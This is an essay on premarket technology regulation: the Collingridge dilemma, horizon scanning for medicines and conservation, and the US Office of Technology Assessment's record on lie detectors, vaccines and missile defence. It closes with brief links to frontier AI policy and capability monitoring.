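# Regulating technologies before they reach the market: the tools, their track record and their fit with frontier AI

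## What it means to regulate a technology before it is sold

Premarket regulation covers the measures a government applies to a technology before anyone sells it or many people use it. A drug company must satisfy a regulator before it markets a medicine, and an aircraft maker must do the same before an airline can carry passengers in a new design. Governments also have milder measures, such as expert studies, temporary halts and supervised trials. All of these face the Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line that *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) repeats. Early in a technology's life, nobody knows enough about its effects to say what a government should change, and by the time the effects are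 plain, change is slow and expensive.

The motor car caused some harms that were obvious early and others that were understood only decades later. In 1905, when a British Royal Commission began to review the laws on motor cars, Parliament kept receiving complaints about dust. Hansard (1905), the record of parliamentary debates, shows an MP asking whether the Commission could consider the dust's effect on roadside cottagers, and a minister replying that it could. Ten months later, according to Hansard (1906), local bodies were still sending the government resolutions about this "vexatious and damaging nuisance". The Commission made 24 proposals, including, according to Cunnane's *Royal conclusions*, a 5 mph limit for heavy vehicles without resilient tyres and a vehicle tax to pay for better roads. The Commission could not have known about photochemical smog, which the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit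 traced to car exhaust only in the 1950s, as Parson recounts in *Social Control of Technological Risks*.

By 1994 people knew much more. A Royal Commission on environmental pollution proposed doubling the price of petrol by 2005, a plan the public might just accept, according to The Independent's *Slamming on the brakes* (1994). Another article in The Independent objected that acting on the Commission's report would hit car makers, airlines, supermarkets and every other business whose staff or customers needed to travel. Other technologies and people's livelihoods have come to depend on the car, a condition Collingridge calls entrenchment, so a government that wants to change the car has to change them too.

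Cars were already on sale in 1905, which makes it unclear what counts as "early" in this argument. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge is not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean. They also find that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and they doubt that these still hold now that practical purposes steer even basic research. If researchers are working towards a use from the start, outsiders can ask about it just as early.

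Experience since 1980 has also made the dilemma look less severe. Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and found that industrial democracies had often managed new risks well. Some new technologies posed familiar hazards that engineers could estimate, such as fuel use, emissions and waste, without decades of experience with the machine. In civil aviation and nuclear power the hazards were harder to calculate, but a small number of competent operators ran the systems, engineers built in layers of redundancy, and hardly anyone opposed strict control. The harder cases involved a newly discovered mechanism of harm (such as chlorofluorocarbons damaging the ozone layer), effects that depended on how people chose to use the technology, or a technology too loosely defined to regulate as one object. Parson put artificial intelligence in the last group. Even the successes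 often came late. For example, manufacturers put millions of polluting cars on the road before anyone started reducing their emissions.

Collingridge spent much of his effort on remedies, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that the many authors who cite the dilemma seldom engage with the rest of his work. He advised favouring technologies whose mistakes are easy to fix. He defined the "control cost" of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and he found that long lead times, large units, heavy capital investment and dependence on special infrastructure raise it. A government can therefore ease the dilemma by learning about a technology's effects sooner or by keeping the technology easy to change for longer, and premarket tools do some of both.

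### Acting before sale and acting after it

Much of the law on dangerous products applies only once people are using them. Liability lets people sue for harm they have suffered. A recall takes a faulty product back from its buyers. Monitoring collects reports of what happens in use. For advanced AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as collecting data on where companies have integrated a model, how people use the resulting applications, and what incidents and other effects occur.

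The classic argument against relying on liability and leaving developers alone until something goes wrong comes from the economist Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In the model, each party can spend an amount *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. Society is best off if each party minimises the total cost, *x + p(x)h*. Under liability, though, a party pays only if someone sues, which happens with probability *q*, and it can never pay more than its assets *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)* instead. A company with assets of 10 million that could do 100 million of harm, and has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, will therefore take only as much care as if the harm were 5 million.

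Regulation, in the same model, means a standard of care that everyone must meet before operating. It applies even to firms that could not pay for the harm they cause or might never be sued. But because the regulator cannot observe each party's *h*, it sets one standard to suit the average, so safe firms spend too much on care and dangerous firms too little. Regulation does better than liability when lawsuits are unlikely, when assets are small relative to the possible harm, or when the parties are similar. Using both is often best, because liability pushes the more dangerous firms above the standard, which lets the regulator set it lower. If the threat of paying damages is weak enough, however, liability adds nothing. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, also considers administrative costs.

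This makes a good case for acting before sale wherever a product could do more harm than its maker could pay for, or where victims could not trace the harm to its source. But the model leaves out the situation that worried Collingridge. In Shavell's model, the parties know how much harm they might do, or they know one component of it and the regulator knows the other. With a really new technology, both the parties and the regulator may lack this information, and then the regulator has no average on which to base a standard. The most valuable thing a premarket tool can do then may be to produce it.

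A tool is premarket if the public authority steps in before the product is sold, regardless of when the developer responds. Liability is therefore not a premarket tool, even though a firm that expects lawsuits may design a safer product years before anyone can sue.

### What the tools do

Premarket tools differ most in what they require of a developer and in whether a regulator can use them to keep a product off the market.

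| Function | Tools | What the developer must do | Can it keep a product off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of technologies that may need a policy response; technology assessment, a study of likely effects and policy options for lawmakers or the public | Nothing | No |
| Halt | Moratorium on a line of research or a product | Stop until a set date or condition | Yes, while it lasts and people obey it |
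| Supervise a trial | Regulatory sandbox | Test the product on real users for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relaxed rules | Only in part, by limiting the trial |
| Require notice | Notification | Tell the regulator before selling | Only if the regulator objects in time |
| Require permission | Approval, clearance by equivalence, certification | Supply evidence and wait for a yes | Yes |

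Tools for gathering information can be used earliest, and they bind nobody. The OECD's *Regulating for the future* recommends horizon scanning to close the gap between what governments and developers know, and regulatory experiments for much the same reason. A sandbox yields more practical information. According to the UK government, live trials let a business find out whether its product is viable before it has full market access, and they let the regulator learn too.

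Notification and approval rules both require a company to send a file to an agency before selling a product. If the agency does nothing, the company can sell the product under a notification rule but not under an approval rule. Global Tobacco Control counts 24 jurisdictions that require companies to notify the authorities before introducing heated tobacco products, which is a much lighter demand than proving that the products are acceptable.

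Permission comes in several forms. In approval, a regulator judges evidence about the product itself. In clearance by equivalence, the developer only has to show that the product is substantially similar to one already on sale. Certification is a finding that a design meets set safety standards, which the regulator reaches in stages during development. As *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes, US aviation law separates the type certificate, which covers an aircraft's design, from the production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of it.

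A government can also move from one tool to another as its worries grow. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches such a path for frontier models, general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. At first, companies would notify the government before training one. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need permission to begin training. All three requirements would apply before there was a product to sell.

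The definition of a frontier model is relative, so a rule that uses it will cover a changing set of systems. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) define frontier models as the most capable foundation models, which are costly general-purpose models that can power many different applications. Their examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. This rapid change worsens what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats the pacing problem as a second difficulty alongside the Collingridge dilemma, and notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

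### When a tool has shaped a technology early

It is easy to show that a rule existed before a product went on sale, and much harder to show that the rule made a difference. Three questions decide whether a tool shaped a technology early:

1. What changed in the design of the product, in the time it reached the market, or in whether it came to exist at all?
2. Can the change be traced to the tool?
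3. What would probably have happened without the tool?

A delay counts as a change, and so does a developer's decision to abandon a product. Compliance paperwork does not count if the developer released the product as planned.

The third question causes most of the difficulty, as two cases from *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (Meyers and de Streel, 2026) show. (The project's supporters included Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators.) Neither case involves a premarket tool in the strict sense, but the same reasoning applies. Europe required its mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM, while the United States let several standards compete. Meyers and de Streel link the European mandate to the rise of Nokia and Ericsson in the 1990s. The mandate is an obvious possible cause, but both companies had already worked closely on GSM during the 1980s, and the standard might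 have spread widely without it. The United States is only one comparison, and it differed from Europe in many other ways.

The other case is GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Lawmakers hoped it would create a thriving European industry in privacy-enhancing technology, but none appeared. The law does seem to have shifted firms from radical innovations towards incremental ones, which would count as shaping technology even though nobody intended it.

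Economists have had a version of this argument since 1991, when Michael Porter proposed that strict environmental rules can encourage innovation. Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence that such rules steer innovation and prompt some innovations that would not otherwise have happened. The claim that they also make firms more productive overall is more controversial. The three questions above depend only on the first two claims.

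The criteria deliberately exclude whether the outcome was good. Biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s, before and after the Asilomar conference, and no catastrophe followed when the work resumed. Parson points out that this could be good risk management or a gamble that succeeded. The tighter laboratory rules that followed from the episode are better evidence of influence than the absence of a disaster.

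### The evidence and its biases

The most convincing way to estimate a rule's effect is to compare similar firms, some subject to the rule and some not. This is seldom possible with premarket rules, because they usually cover everyone who wants to sell in a given market. Researchers then have to compare countries, but a company that sells worldwide may build one version of its product to meet the strictest country's rules, which makes the comparison unreliable.

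Before-and-after studies are easier to do but also easier to misread. Parson reports that estimated yearly deaths from coal-fired power generation in the United States fell from 23,600 in 2004 to 13,200 in 2010, and credits tighter controls. That may well be right, but the two totals alone don't show how much of the fall came from cleaner plants and how much from burning less coal. Tools that act before sale are also hard to study this way because a product that did not yet exist has no "before" to measure. Researchers have to use a measure such as the number of new products each year, which many other things also affect.

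The remaining method is to reconstruct events from documents such as applications, minutes, letters and design records. This is often the best way to trace a change to its cause. If an engineer removed a feature a week after the regulator objected to it, the files may show it. They are much less useful for working out what the engineer would have done without the objection. People also write documents for a purpose. A company fighting a rule has reason to exaggerate its cost, and an agency defending its budget has reason to exaggerate its achievements. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI policy should draw on historical cases and simulations as well as observed harms, because the science of evaluating AI is still immature. That seems sensible, but there is a selection problem in using historical cases.

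A company that expects a regulator to refuse its product may abandon it early and never apply, leaving few traces. Premarket tools keep both dangerous and useful products off the market this way, and nobody can tell from the surviving files which group is larger. The cases people remember also distort the record. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, is well known because the outcome was so bad in some countries and so much better in the United States. Routine reviews that changed nothing get little attention, so the well-known cases probably make premarket tools look more decisive than they usually are.

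Governments could correct some of this by checking afterwards what their rules had done, but they seldom do it well. The OECD has found in successive surveys that its members' evaluation of existing rules lags behind their use of other regulatory management tools. The best cases are therefore the few where documents survive from both the developer and the regulator and where a comparable market went without the tool.

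## Horizon scanning for technologies that have not arrived

Horizon scanners draw up a short list of technologies or threats that few people have noticed yet, and pass it to someone who may need to respond. They cover more topics in less depth than the Office of Technology Assessment did in its studies for the US Congress, or than the experts who advised Britain on mitochondrial donation, an IVF technique that uses a donor's egg.

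### How a scan works

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland, in *Scanning horizons in research, policy and practice*, describe the stages of a horizon scan, drawing on the one that conservation scientists have run every year since 2009. The organisers first decide what they want to know, how far ahead to look and who will use the answer. A US Forest Service team began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a trial run that this was far too broad, and narrowed it to forests.

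Then people gather signals. In the conservation scan, about 25 experts spend several months reading papers and websites, attending conferences and asking colleagues. Each anonymously submits short summaries of two to five issues. Other scanners use software to collect news, patents and social media posts. Software can process far more text, but most searches depend on keywords, so users must already know roughly what to look for. It also can't read what companies keep secret, a serious limit when scanning for commercial technology.

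The conservation scientists filter the long list with a version of the Delphi method, in which experts rate the same items more than once, anonymously. Everyone first scores each issue for novelty, plausibility and likely impact. The organisers keep perhaps twice as many issues as they finally want and give each expert about five to investigate. They usually assign each issue to people who don't specialise in it, since non-specialists should have fewer preconceptions and the specialists will contribute to the discussion anyway. The group then meets to debate every issue without knowing who proposed it, and each person scores the issues again in private. The 15 highest-scoring issues go into a journal article. The panel for *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2025* (2024) started with 96 issues.

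Even with this procedure, participants drift towards important topics that are already well known. The organisers can ask each person whether they have heard of an issue before, and drop the familiar ones. According to *Conservation issues on the horizon* (The Applied Ecologist's Blog, 2019), the most successful issues have often been specific, such as lionfish colonising the Atlantic. The whole exercise has a budget of £9,000 a year.

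The weakest stage of a horizon scan is handing the results to policymakers. A policymaker may have time to read 15 to 20 half-page summaries, but deciding which of them deserve action is a separate task, best done with officials. When academics run a scan on their own initiative, nobody in government is clearly responsible for using it. Wintle and colleagues suspect that such scans go unused more often than those a government has requested.

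### Notice for the English health service

Health services have dealt with this by tying scanning to a decision they already have to make. Agencies from several European countries began exchanging information in 1997, and in 1999 their group became EuroScan, a network of public bodies that look out for new drugs, devices and procedures. It is now the International HealthTechScan, according to HITAP's *Horizon Scanning in the European Union*. *Early awareness and alert systems* (Gutierrez-Ibarluzea, Simpson and Benguria-Arrate, 2012) surveyed EuroScan's 20 member agencies. All filtered what they found, and most then ranked it, commonly by the number of patients, the likely clinical benefit, the economic impact and how fast doctors would adopt it. Fewer than half of the agencies contacted companies.

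In *Ready for the future?*, Vogler (2022) found that only six of 44 European countries systematically used horizon scanning for medicines in 2019. Interest in scanning had revived after 2014, when the hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir was launched at a very high price and policymakers admitted they were unprepared. Italy and the UK already had scanning systems by then.

In England, the NIHR Innovation Observatory does this work. It is a publicly funded centre at Newcastle University that replaced an older one in Birmingham in 2017. Its main customer is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the National Health Service should pay for a medicine. Observatory staff search trial registries and news, meet companies to discuss their pipelines, and check UK PharmaScan, a confidential database that companies fill in. They track medicines that might get a licence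 within about five years and send NICE a "technology briefing" on each suitable one. Until November 2021, a briefing was due 17 to 20 months before the expected licence or launch, as Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2023) report in *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment*. The two bodies then extended this to up to 24 months. By late 2025 the Observatory had sent more than 1,200 briefings, according to Khan, Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues (2025) in *OP45 Adapting To Change*.

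NICE needs the time because a standard appraisal takes at least 245 days from formal referral, and before that NICE has to select the topic and define the question. If it recommends the medicine, the health service normally has three months to start funding it. If NICE began the appraisal only once the medicine was licensed, patients would wait for most of a year.

The government now gives companies a reason to supply the information early. Under guidance updated in April 2026, *Get medicines to NHS patients earlier via the MHRA-NICE aligned pathway*, NICE can publish its decision on a medicine on the same day the medicine is licensed, which should bring it to patients three to six months sooner. The pathway is optional, but a company that wants to use it must register the medicine on PharmaScan at least three years before the expected licence.

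Khan and colleagues followed up the 693 topics that the Observatory submitted between April 2017 and October 2021. NICE prioritised 94% of them, but by November 2021 only 70 had led to published guidance. Another 137 had been dropped or put on hold, most often because the company had abandoned its licence application or declined to send NICE evidence. NICE also sent 27 back, usually because they had been submitted too early. Most of the 70 concerned new uses for medicines that were already licensed.

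### How accurate the scans are

*Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) evaluated the Birmingham centre's predictions as if they were a diagnostic test. It compared the centre's predictions of each technology's impact with experts' assessments three to five years later. The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that proved important (sensitivity) and passed over 73% of the rest (specificity), but only 14% of the technologies it picked out proved important.

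These figures are compatible because important technologies are rare. They imply that about six in every 100 technologies were important, and that the centre would have identified four of those, missed two and raised about 25 false alarms. That may be a worthwhile trade-off, since a false alarm takes up some staff time and a miss could be another drug like sofosbuvir. But the study included so few important technologies that the confidence interval for the 71% runs from 36% to 92%, so the true share of misses could be anywhere from 8% to 64%.

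Simpson and colleagues also point out that warning systems exist partly to control how fast technologies spread. If the health service heeds a warning and holds a technology back, the technology has less impact, so the successful warning is counted as a false alarm.

Scanners also have to get a technology's arrival date right. Doos, Ward and colleagues (2016), in *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions*, checked companies' forecasts for 123 drugs licensed between 2009 and 2013. The companies predicted their licence application date to within a month in 44% of cases, and the licence date in 24%. Later forecasts were only slightly more accurate. Of the licence dates forecast in the final two years, 17 of 63 were accurate, against 9 of the 45 forecast earlier. When a new drug's licence came later than forecast, the delay averaged about ten months, longer than NICE's minimum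 appraisal. The sample leaves out every drug that never got a licence, so it probably makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Spanish agencies have tried a different check, which is to see how many of the technologies they identify later receive a full assessment. Their network identified 338 emerging technologies other than drugs between 2016 and 2023. *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning* (Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary analysis of those from the network's main sources, found that 31% were later fully assessed and that the scanners had identified all of these three years beforehand. Three years is useful notice, but the same network carries out assessments and may be more likely to assess technologies its own scanners have already identified.

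Outside health, the best evidence comes from *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which reviews the first global conservation scan. For each of the 15 topics that the panel chose in 2009, it reviews what had happened since, counts scientific and news articles before and after the scan, and uses Delphi-style scoring to judge how much the topic's importance had changed. Five topics, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones to collect environmental data, had become widely prominent and had widespread effects. Six had developed moderately, one had had little effect and three had not emerged.

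Eleven out of 15 is a respectable score for topics chosen because they were obscure. In a 2010 survey of conservation organisations, for example, 77% had not heard of microplastics as an issue. However, Sutherland led both the scan and the review, and a rising number of articles is a better measure of attention than of harm. The review also does not count the important developments that the panel missed in 2009, as Wintle and colleagues acknowledge.

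### Why a correct warning can change nothing

In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust particles were sharp and jagged under the microscope and that breathing them injured workers. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of 14 case studies published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, begins with this hundred-year gap.

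Deane's warning was better than most that a horizon scan produces. She had identified the material, the likely mechanism and the victims, and she worked for the government. But her job was to inspect workplaces, and she had no power over what companies sold. Asbestos was also well established by then. Manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it within 20 years of the start of mining, according to the European Environment Agency. An assurance in 1906 that factories were getting the dust under control was "authoritative but unsubstantiated", according to slides from CCCEP (2015), a British climate research centre. Britain regulated dust in asbestos factories in 1931, but builders could go on installing the material for decades.

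Anyone who wanted to wait could therefore say that the problem was already being dealt with, and the people who would have lost out from action were easier to identify than those who would fall ill many years later. Horizon scanners face a milder version of this problem by design, because they look for issues before the evidence is solid, while officials are supposed to base policy on solid evidence.

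The agency's cases don't show that governments should act on every warning, because in all of them the warning proved right. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* reports that the agency found no false alarm strong enough to include. But the 14% figure from Birmingham suggests that false alarms are common when scanners write down their predictions in advance.

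The Australian government uses an online system that collects reports of animal and plant disease from around the world. The system picked up a report of oyster herpes virus on a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching revealed that French businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad. Wintle and colleagues report that Australia responded by decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. It helped that the warning reached an authority that already controlled the border, and that the remedy was specific and probably cheap.

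In that case a change in the rules can be traced to a scan, which meets two of the three conditions for early influence, although nobody knows whether the virus would otherwise have arrived. But the scan concerned a disease, and there are far fewer examples of scanning altering a technology. A British research funder has used conservation scans in its strategic planning. English health scanning has plausibly shortened the wait between a medicine's licensing and its use, and a change in timing counts as influence. It is less clear how much the scanners contributed, because a company that hopes to sell to the health service has its own reasons to contact NICE. There is also little sign that a briefing changes the medicine itself, which is usually in clinical trials by the time NICE learns of it. Wintle and colleagues say that no one has yet tested how effectively scanning informs policy.

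### Public monitoring of AI capabilities

General scans now include AI, and BES-Net's *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* mentions new AI tools among that year's 15 issues. Public bodies also track AI capabilities directly. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by some 30 countries, came out in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Shorter updates came out in between because yearly publication was too slow. In December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, published a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

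Particular decisions are hard to trace to either publication. The international report summarises evidence and deliberately recommends no policies. Its first update, in October 2025, noted that several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make weapons. Those companies had acted months earlier, based on their own tests, so the update cannot have caused their decision.

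Most of this work measures models that already exist, so it is closer to monitoring than to horizon scanning. Only the trend line looks ahead, and it shows that a government would have little time. If the eight-month doubling continued, the tasks would become eight times longer over the 24 months' notice that NICE gets for a new drug. Horizon scanning for drugs can look that far ahead because clinical trials take years and leave public records, whereas an AI developer can train and release a model within months.

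## Technology assessment offices and the laws they influenced

The best-known producer of technology assessments was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress from 1972 to 1995. It published about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's history, *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The Act that created OTA required it to provide "early indications" of a technology's likely good and bad effects, but its best-documented successes concerned a machine that employers had used for years and a vaccine that was already on sale.

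### An office that waited for requests

OTA grew out of two concerns, which *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) traces through the congressional hearings of the 1960s. Emilio Daddario, who chaired a House subcommittee on science, wanted to foresee the harm technology could do, especially to the environment. Many of his colleagues mainly wanted technical advice from outside the president's agencies, which had far more experts than Congress.

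Daddario's aim met more resistance. The economist Larry Ruff told the subcommittee that societies are too complex for any committee to work out a technology's effects, even in hindsight, and that charging polluters a fee would work better. Critics of government interference called the idea "technology arrestment". Daddario replied that nobody intended to regulate "every gadget that comes down", and he and his allies began to present the office as a source of information. Other members feared that the office would take over their powers. Kunkle concludes that Congress kept tight control of OTA and made it an agency that answered requests rather than the independent early-warning body it might have been. Committees tend to ask about subjects that are already controversial, so this choice probably led OTA to study technologies later in their life.

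Any congressional committee chair could request a study from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), as could OTA's director or its board. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA's staff first checked that they could do the work and that members of both parties were interested, and the board then decided whether to go ahead. For each major study, the staff picked an advisory panel of experts and interested parties, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. In *The OTA Legacy*, the agency explains that it wanted a wide range of views from these panels and did not try to get them to agree.

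Staff at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) made the final decisions about what went into a report. At the Institute of Medicine, which also advises on health policy, the expert committee controls the study. *Office of Technology Assessment Health Program* argues that OTA's arrangement usually made little difference but occasionally led to a stronger report because the staff knew how Congress worked.

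Reports laid out policy options, with the case for and against each, and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha of Carnegie Mellon University, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, argues that this suited members of Congress, many of whom want a trustworthy account of their options rather than a single recommendation from outsiders.

A full OTA assessment took one to two years. Congress gave the office $2 million for 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995, its largest budget before adjusting for inflation. By the time it closed, OTA had a staff of about 200, and nearly 5,000 outsiders a year served on its panels or attended its workshops.

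### Lie detectors

In February 1983 a House committee asked OTA whether polygraph (lie detector) tests were scientifically valid. In March a directive from President Reagan let agencies require federal employees to take the tests during investigations of leaked classified information, and in October his administration extended the policy to routine screening of people with access to the most sensitive secrets.

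The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found ten field studies of criminal investigations that met minimum scientific standards. On average, examiners in these studies correctly identified 86% of guilty people and wrongly judged 19% of innocent people to be lying. The error rate for innocent people ranged from 0 to 75% across studies, so OTA declined to give an overall measure of accuracy. It found almost no research on screening, where the examiner has no particular crime to ask about.

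It also explained why screening would probably produce more false accusations than criminal investigations do. Suppose that 50 people in 1,000 are guilty and the test is right 95% of the time. It will pick out about 47 of the guilty, but also about 47 of the 950 innocent, so half of the people who fail will have done nothing wrong. If only one person in 1,000 is guilty, about 50 innocent people will fail along with the guilty one. At that rate, even if the test were right 99% of the time, about ten innocent people would fail for each guilty one.

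In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which stops most private employers from testing staff or job applicants. According to *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989), the law eliminated 85% of existing tests. In Congress, supporters of the bill quoted the conclusion about screening from OTA's study, and the first two senators named on the bill, Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, both served on OTA's board.

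The House Government Operations Committee, which had asked for OTA's study, had already reported in 1965 and 1976 that science did not support polygraph testing. Its chairman was acting against the Defense Department's plans by July 1983, before OTA had finished.

The Act also did not restrict the tests that had prompted the study, because it exempts federal, state and local governments, as Samuel Merritt University's staff notice *Employee Polygraph Protection Act* points out. The CIA's internal memo *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988) reported that both chambers had passed the bill by veto-proof margins and that the agency could still raise any concerns its exemptions did not cover. OTA's arithmetic applies equally to intelligence agencies and shops, so lawmakers based the exemptions on something other than the evidence. The study most likely gave opponents of the polygraph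 a better argument for a law that many of them already wanted.

### A vaccine that Medicare covered and one that it did not

Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, began in 1965 with a rule against paying for preventive care. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration approved a vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia, and Merck began selling it in February 1978. Two months later the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) began a small study of the vaccine's costs and benefits, with particular attention to Medicare. Reviewers encouraged the staff to widen the study, which became *A Review of Selected Federal Vaccine and Immunization Policies* (1979).

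The study compared the cost and health effects of vaccinating people with those of treating pneumonia when it occurred. Its main estimate assumed that pneumococcal bacteria caused 15% of all pneumonia, that the vaccine was 80% effective and that immunity lasted eight years. The staff varied these figures to test the result and concluded that the vaccine was cost-effective. In December 1980 Congress voted to have Medicare cover the vaccine, and in July 1981 it became the first preventive technology the program paid for.

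OTA was keen to point out the connection. Its director, John Gibbons, wrote in OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress for 1980* (1981) that the agency had done "some key analysis" on the issue. OTA's *Update of Federal Activities Regarding the Use of Pneumococcal Vaccine* (1984) adds that Congress referred to the 1979 report in its deliberations. OTA depended on Congress for money, so it had an obvious reason to say such things. Michael Riddiough, who had directed the study and by 1982 worked for the drug manufacturers' association, was more modest. He wrote in *Federal Policy For Pneumococcal Immunization and Its Implementation in the Medicare Program* that chance and political considerations unrelated to the science had played an important role. His account is fairly convincing because he had more reason than most people to credit the study.

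The influenza vaccine provides the best evidence on how much the analysis mattered. In early 1980 another House committee asked OTA to repeat the analysis for influenza, and the staff used a similar computer model for *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981). *Adult Immunization Priorities in the United States* lists both OTA studies among those that found vaccinating older people cost-effective. Members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills to cover influenza vaccine, but Medicare did not pay for it for all older people until 1993.

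The office used much the same method in both studies, for the same insurer, and reached similar conclusions. Congress acted on the first within 15 months but took about 12 years to act on the second. The comparison is imperfect, because people need a new influenza vaccination every year and the federal campaign against swine flu in 1976 had ended in lawsuits over alleged injuries. Still, it suggests that a favourable assessment was far from enough to produce a law.

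Even the successful study had a limited effect. By 1984 perhaps 20 to 25% of Americans over 65 had received the pneumococcal vaccine, and OTA concluded that Medicare coverage alone would not reach the rest. The coverage law changed who paid for the vaccine but not the vaccine itself, which had already been on sale for nearly three years.

### Technologies that were still in development

OTA sometimes studied a technology before anyone could buy it. In 1980 it assessed a new form of public transport, in which driverless vehicles would each carry 12 passengers along their own guideways at up to 40 mph. The federal government was paying companies to develop several versions. OTA advised against picking one yet because it was too early to tell which would be best, and warned that industry might never sell any of them. It also listed open questions, such as how the vehicles would cope with snow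 and whether people would share a small cabin with strangers.

This is the Collingridge dilemma in practice. The designs were still easy to change, but OTA knew too little about their effects to say how Congress should change them. A list of open questions helps engineers and the officials who fund them, but it gives lawmakers little to put in a bill.

OTA was more definite about missile defence. In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against ballistic missiles, and in 1984 OTA published a sharply critical background paper on using beam weapons in space for this purpose. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias and of revealing sensitive information, and experts from the missile programme and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the paper's technical accuracy. Gibbons asked three analysts to review the paper,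 and they commended it and told him not to withdraw it, although Heritage regarded them as unsympathetic to missile defence. Graves and Kosar (2018) write in *Bring in the Nerds* that the scheme turned out not to be viable with 1980s technology.

OTA gave Congress an early and apparently correct warning about a technology that did not yet exist. Congress kept funding the programme anyway, and Graves and Kosar think the warning's main political effect was to contribute to OTA's closure.

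OTA's influence on institutions was sometimes easier to see. Congress created a National Center for Health Care Technology in 1978, though it lasted only until 1981. *Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology* says OTA's early health studies helped prompt the centre's creation.

### Why Congress closed it

The most common complaint about OTA, from both friends and opponents, was that it was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. Supporters replied that the staff also helped while a study was under way. In 1980, for example, they testified to committees 17 times and provided 249 briefings and responses. That is a fair answer when a committee has a bill in front of it and can ask for what it needs, but a weaker one when the technology changes during the one or two years a full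 study takes.

Critics also said that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, argued in 1995 that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, could do OTA's work. Senator Daniel Inouye answered that auditors are not scientists and that the research service was busy with members' requests. Later events mostly support Inouye. Most of the research service's analysis takes hours, days or weeks, and the auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), published only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020.

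The charge of partisanship did OTA the most damage. The journalist Donald Lambro complained in 1980 that its studies followed Kennedy's interests and opinions, and many conservatives came to agree with him because of the missile defence paper. Yet the 1984 Heritage Foundation paper that attacked OTA over missile defence also praised the agency's quality controls and said it performed an important function. Peha thinks some suspicion was inevitable because one party dominated Congress for most of OTA's life, leaving the other to wonder whom the agency served.

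Assessing a technology requires value judgments about which effects are worth studying and what counts as a benefit. Richard Sclove argued in a report for the Woodrow Wilson Center that OTA's air of objectivity hid these judgments. A board with equal numbers from each party doesn't solve this, because both parties may overlook the same thing.

In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argues that OTA was careful to stay neutral because that was the safest way to serve many committees, in two chambers and two parties, any of which could turn against it. An adviser with a single boss, by contrast, is under pressure to support that boss's policies. Neutrality worked for a time. When a newly elected Republican senator tried to remove OTA's funding in the early 1980s, other Republicans stopped him.

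But neutrality did not make OTA indispensable to anyone. The Republicans who won control of Congress in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's spending on itself, and OTA was the smallest of its support agencies. Graves and Kosar point out that Congress could close OTA without disrupting its daily business, which was not true of the research service. Closing OTA saved about $22 million a year. Some members tried and failed to keep a smaller version inside the research service, and OTA closed on 29 September 1995.

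### Lay panels in Denmark

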